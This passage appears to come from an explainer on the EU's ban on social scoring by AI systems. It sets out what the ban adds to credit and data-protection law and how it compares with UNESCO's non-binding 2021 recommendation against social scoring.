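This reply is convincing for credit, where the law specifies which data lenders may use. It is weaker for tenant screening, car insurance and scores of customers' value, which have no comparable EU-wide list. People who object to a score in these areas have to rely mostly on general principles such as fairness and necessity, and companies can usually argue that their data are relevant.

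The ban adds to the older laws. It covers companies that sell a scoring system as well as those that use it, and it protects people whom discrimination law does not, such as those who move often. A company can't avoid the ban by asking for consent. The maximum fine is also higher than the GDPR's, which is €20 million or 4% of turnover. If authorities read "unrelated context" strictly, the ban could matter a good deal to insurers and data brokers.

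The EU's ban is much narrower than a recommendation that UNESCO's 193 member states, including China, adopted in November 2021, which says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The recommendation has no list of conditions for a company's lawyers to exploit, but it doesn't define social scoring, so a government can support it and insist that its own system is something else. It is also not binding, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it, whereas someone who has been scored could one day use the EU's ban in a complaint.
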